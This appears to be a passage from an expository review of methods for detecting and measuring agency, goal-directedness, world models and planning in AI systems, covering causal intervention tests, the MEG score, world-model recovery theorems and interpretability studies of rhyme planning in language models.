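Kenton and colleagues go beyond recorded behaviour by changing what a system's outputs do and checking whether its policy adapts. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and choosing left gets it with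 probability 0.30. The test goes like this:

1. List the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. For each one, identify the mechanism that sets its value. The mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the usual place of the cheese.
2. Change one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and see whether the decision rule changes. Keep the change in place over many trials so that the mouse can learn about it. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse should start choosing left.
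3. Repeat the experiment with the choice disconnected from its effects, for instance by putting the mouse in a random square whatever it chooses. If the decision rule no longer responds to where the cheese is, the mouse was adapting for the sake of the consequences, and its choice counts as a decision.
4. Find out what the decision is for. If position no longer affects who gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position was only a means. Nothing in the model comes after the cheese, so the cheese is the goal.

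A thermostat and a frozen policy generally count as agents only when considered together with the process that made them. Kenton and colleagues don't discuss autoencoders, but the same reasoning applies. If a website displays an autoencoder's reconstructions and we change how visitors react to them, the trained network still produces the same images. Retraining it on the same photographs also gives the same network, because the loss doesn't depend on visitors' reactions. Including the training process therefore doesn't make the autoencoder an agent with respect to the website's visitors.

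The answer changes if the loss is one of the variables. If we change the loss to reward photographic negatives, training produces a decoder that outputs negatives. Under the test, the reconstruction then counts as a decision, with low loss as its goal. Kenton and colleagues accept a similar result for a critic, which they treat as an agent whose goal is a small prediction error. An autoencoder in training is an agent in the same limited sense, since its only goal is to reduce its own loss.

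| System | Adapts on its own | Adapts together with the process that made it |
|---|---|---|
| Image autoencoder | No | Only to changes in its loss |
| Thermostat | No | Yes |
| Policy frozen after training on rewards | Generally no | Yes |
| Policy still learning from rewards | Yes | Yes |
| Chess program with built-in rules | No | Yes |

Whether to include the training process depends on what we want to know. To explain why a thermostat's switching suits the room, we should include the process that made it. Kenton and colleagues consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from their makers. But to predict what a robot will do if someone swaps the wires to its wheels, we should test the robot alone.

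The last two rows of the table show that adapting to a rule change isn't a test for planning. If the knight moved differently, a chess program would keep searching ahead with the old rules, so it plans but doesn't adapt. A simple reward learner adapts after enough failures, even if it never simulates a move. A closer test is to give the system a correct description of the change and check whether its choices improve before it has practised. A planner can put the new rule into its transition model and search again at once. But a large enough lookup table that takes the description as an input could also pass, without planning.

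The test can also help check whether a diagram of a system leaves out an incentive. Researchers had proposed a recommender system that chooses articles by predicted clicks, using a model of each user's initial opinions, and that was supposed to have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that such a model usually comes from past clicks. If people start to react differently to recommendations, the click data change, which changes the user model and then the recommender's policy. The recommender therefore adapts to how it influences people, which is evidence of goal-directed influence even though the original diagram shows none.

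To use the method, the experimenter must be able to change each mechanism, and the system must have a way to find out about the change. The proof that the method identifies agents correctly assumes that they always respond in the best possible way. If a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, the method wrongly treats them as one agent.

### Measuring goal-directedness

A yes-or-no test can't distinguish a mouse that always goes towards the cheese from one that usually does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random. If each decision has $k$ options and $U$ is the value of an outcome, the score is

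$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \tfrac{1}{k}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, and $\pi_\beta$ is the policy we would expect from something that pursues $U$ with competence $\beta$. For a single decision, $\pi_\beta$ gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]}$. This policy is random at $\beta = 0$, and as $\beta$ grows it increasingly favors the action with the highest expected $U$. The formula uses the $\beta$ that best predicts the system's actions, so a system can score as goal-directed even if it pursues its goal clumsily.

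Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$. A random guess gets $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. A rock that can do only one thing also scores zero, because $\ln 1 = 0$, so this measure rules out Beck's simplest example.

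MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where an agent has to get from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes blows it a square closer to the edge. The score fell towards zero as they increased how often the policies acted at random, from 10% to 90% of the time. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, the best policy's score for this goal fell, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the score stayed high when they used a neural network to search for the goal that best explained the behaviour. The best policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so it appears to be strongly pursuing a narrower goal.

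MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect, so an autoencoder scores zero for the next photograph in its dataset. A thermostat gets the maximum score for room temperature if every switch it makes is the single best choice for its set point. The thermostat with the rewired heater, which always makes the worst choice, also gets the maximum, because the score treats consistent failure and consistent success alike. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a policy a negative score instead.

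The score depends heavily on the choice of outcome. With a flexible enough set of goals, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues don't expect to learn much by scoring a language model for the text it writes. A low score may only mean that nobody measured the outcome the system was pursuing. The formula uses only a system's policy, so Beck's planner and lookup table always get the same score.

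### What broad competence implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, anyone can recover a model of its environment from its policy. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent sees the current state and receives a goal, which is either a sequence of subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent must reach every goal of depth up to $n$ with at least $1 - \delta$ times the highest possible probability of success.

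The proof works by offering the agent bets. In the cold room, heating for an hour warms the room with probability 0.8. Suppose an outsider doesn't know this but can give the agent goals. One goal is to heat the cold room ten times, letting it cool in between, so that either at most seven attempts work or more than seven do. The agent can't control whether an attempt works, but it must commit to one of the two alternatives through its actions. "More than seven" succeeds 68% of the time, so a competent agent picks it. "More than eight" succeeds only 38% of the time, so the agent switches to "at most eight" when the goal uses eight instead of seven. The outsider can infer from this switch that heating works about eight times in ten. With waiting instead of heating, the agent switches at one, which matches waiting's true probability of 0.1. Repeating this for each state, action and next state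 gives the whole transition model.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error of a recovered probability $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the probability of 0.8, an agent that does as well as possible gives an error of at most 0.18 with goals up to depth 11 and at most 0.057 with goals up to depth 101. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one still gives an error of at most 0.08 at depth 101. But an imperfect agent may contain almost no information about rare events, because a small absolute error can be large compared with a tiny probability.

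By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect only at goals it must reach in the very next step, its policy puts no bound on any transition probability. For example, if one step is an hour, an agent whose goal is a warm room at the next step will turn on the heat whether heating raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.8 or only from 0.2 to 0.3. Its choice depends only on which action is more likely to succeed.

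An experiment tested a version of the recovery method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents managed longer sequences.

The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 that anything able to control a system must in some sense be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that this theorem shows only that such a controller has a deterministic policy, which could be to do the same thing in every state. Their result requires the agent to have enough information to predict how the environment changes. They think it also supports active inference, because a theory of agents can start from competence, which is measurable, instead of assuming a world model.

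Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan. Their method uses only the action the agent takes for each goal and history. A complete lookup table gives the same actions, so by this standard it contains a world model too. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term "world model" as still ambiguous and notes that people can view even a policy as implicitly containing one. That claim is much weaker than the claim that a system runs rollouts before it acts.

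Richens and colleagues also assumed that the agent sees everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that don't. The earlier *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) concerns agents that cope with changed environments rather than new goals, which Richens and colleagues explain takes more knowledge. For example, an agent may learn from the transition probabilities that cold air and frost on the window appear together, but not which causes which. It can still reach its goals in the unchanged room, but may go wrong when someone starts scraping the window.

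### Plans inside language models

Beck's other solution, looking inside the system, has become partly possible for language models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic. In one test, the model continued a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that the word "rabbit" was already represented in the model at the line break, before it began the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed this representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green" and no longer rhymed.

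These interventions matter because information can be present in a network without affecting what the network does. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether information about a coming rhyme was present and whether it affected the output, using models of more than ten sizes from three open families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. They trained simple linear models, called probes, to read the rhyme from a network's activity at the end of the first line. The probes succeeded in many models, and more clearly in larger ones. They also used activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a network into another to see whether the output changes. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. The other models kept drawing on the rhyme word in the first line. Ma and Rui conclude that a successful probe isn't by itself evidence of a plan.

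*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how a model can rhyme without choosing the word in advance. Suppose the first line ends in "stayed". The larger models in the study begin the second line with little planning. About halfway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line of poetry become active. They cause the network to retrieve the information "rhymes with -ayed" from the end of the first line, and the model then finishes with a word such as "laid". A reader couldn't tell from the finished couplet alone whether the model did this or picked "laid" at the start.

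The most direct attempt to repeat the original finding on small open models failed. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) covers 444 pairs of rhymes and 8,640 generated lines, and no intervention at the line break changed the models' rhymes. The same interventions did change the rhyme when the researchers applied them just before the model wrote it. Activation patching, which doesn't depend on the features used in those interventions, also found no plan at the line break, which makes it less likely that the features had missed one.

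Size is another possible explanation, since the paper puts Claude 3.5 Haiku at a hundred to a thousand times the size of the models it tested. The single positive case in Ma and Rui's study is consistent with this, although one model is weak evidence. Even in the original study, features for the planned word appeared in only about half of the poems. So there is good evidence that some large models sometimes choose a rhyme early, but only weak evidence that language models in general do.

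Choosing a rhyme early is also only part of planning. The interventions show that the chosen word shapes the words before it, and the switch from "rabbit" to "habit" suggests that other candidates were available. The interventions don't show that the model predicted how two different lines would turn out and picked the better one. The target is a word the model will write itself, so the result doesn't show whether the model plans for effects on a reader. On the simulator view, a model might aim for a rhyme only because the poets in its training data did.

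Looking ahead a little can help a model predict even the next word. In a LessWrong discussion titled *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers gives the example of asking Claude what to call someone who studies the stars. Claude must already have selected "astronomer" to begin its answer with "An" instead of "A". The researcher calls this planning on a very small scale.

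### Agency that depends on the description

All these methods need someone to choose the variables first. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a variable can count as a decision in one model of a system and not in another. For example, if the modeller leaves out the real goal, the method labels whatever leads directly to it as the goal.

Abel and colleagues think that no method can avoid such choices, and they apply the point to adaptation as well as to goals. A frozen policy that maps each state of a game to a move changes its moves with the board, but always gives the same move for the same board. Whether it is adaptive depends on whether a change in output is enough or the mapping itself must change. The boundary between agent and environment is also a choice, since one could count a whole neural network as the agent or only its last few layers. Behaviour doesn't determine the goal either,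 because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour.

Once people agree on a frame, the answers aren't arbitrary. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and a speed camera can still measure it. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose the frame that best predicts or explains a system's behaviour. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we should treat something as having goals when it is useful to do so. Beck's preference for the simplest description is a version of this idea. The argument by Abel and colleagues is weaker against a specific claim about planning than against a claim about agency in general. Whether replacing a particular network's activity at a particular line break changes the rhyme doesn't depend on the observer, although calling the result a plan is still an interpretation.

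In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston gives the phrase "as if" a stronger meaning than Beck does. In the free energy principle, he writes, it means a mathematical equivalence. Brain activity can be read as inference under a generative model, and he considers this description exact at the scale of large groups of neurons. He compares it with describing the moon. An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity and describe its movement without approximation, but someone who wants to land there needs to know where the craters are. By the same reasoning, a brain could behave exactly as if it were performing inference, and we would still need a finer description to find out whether it compares possible futures before it acts.
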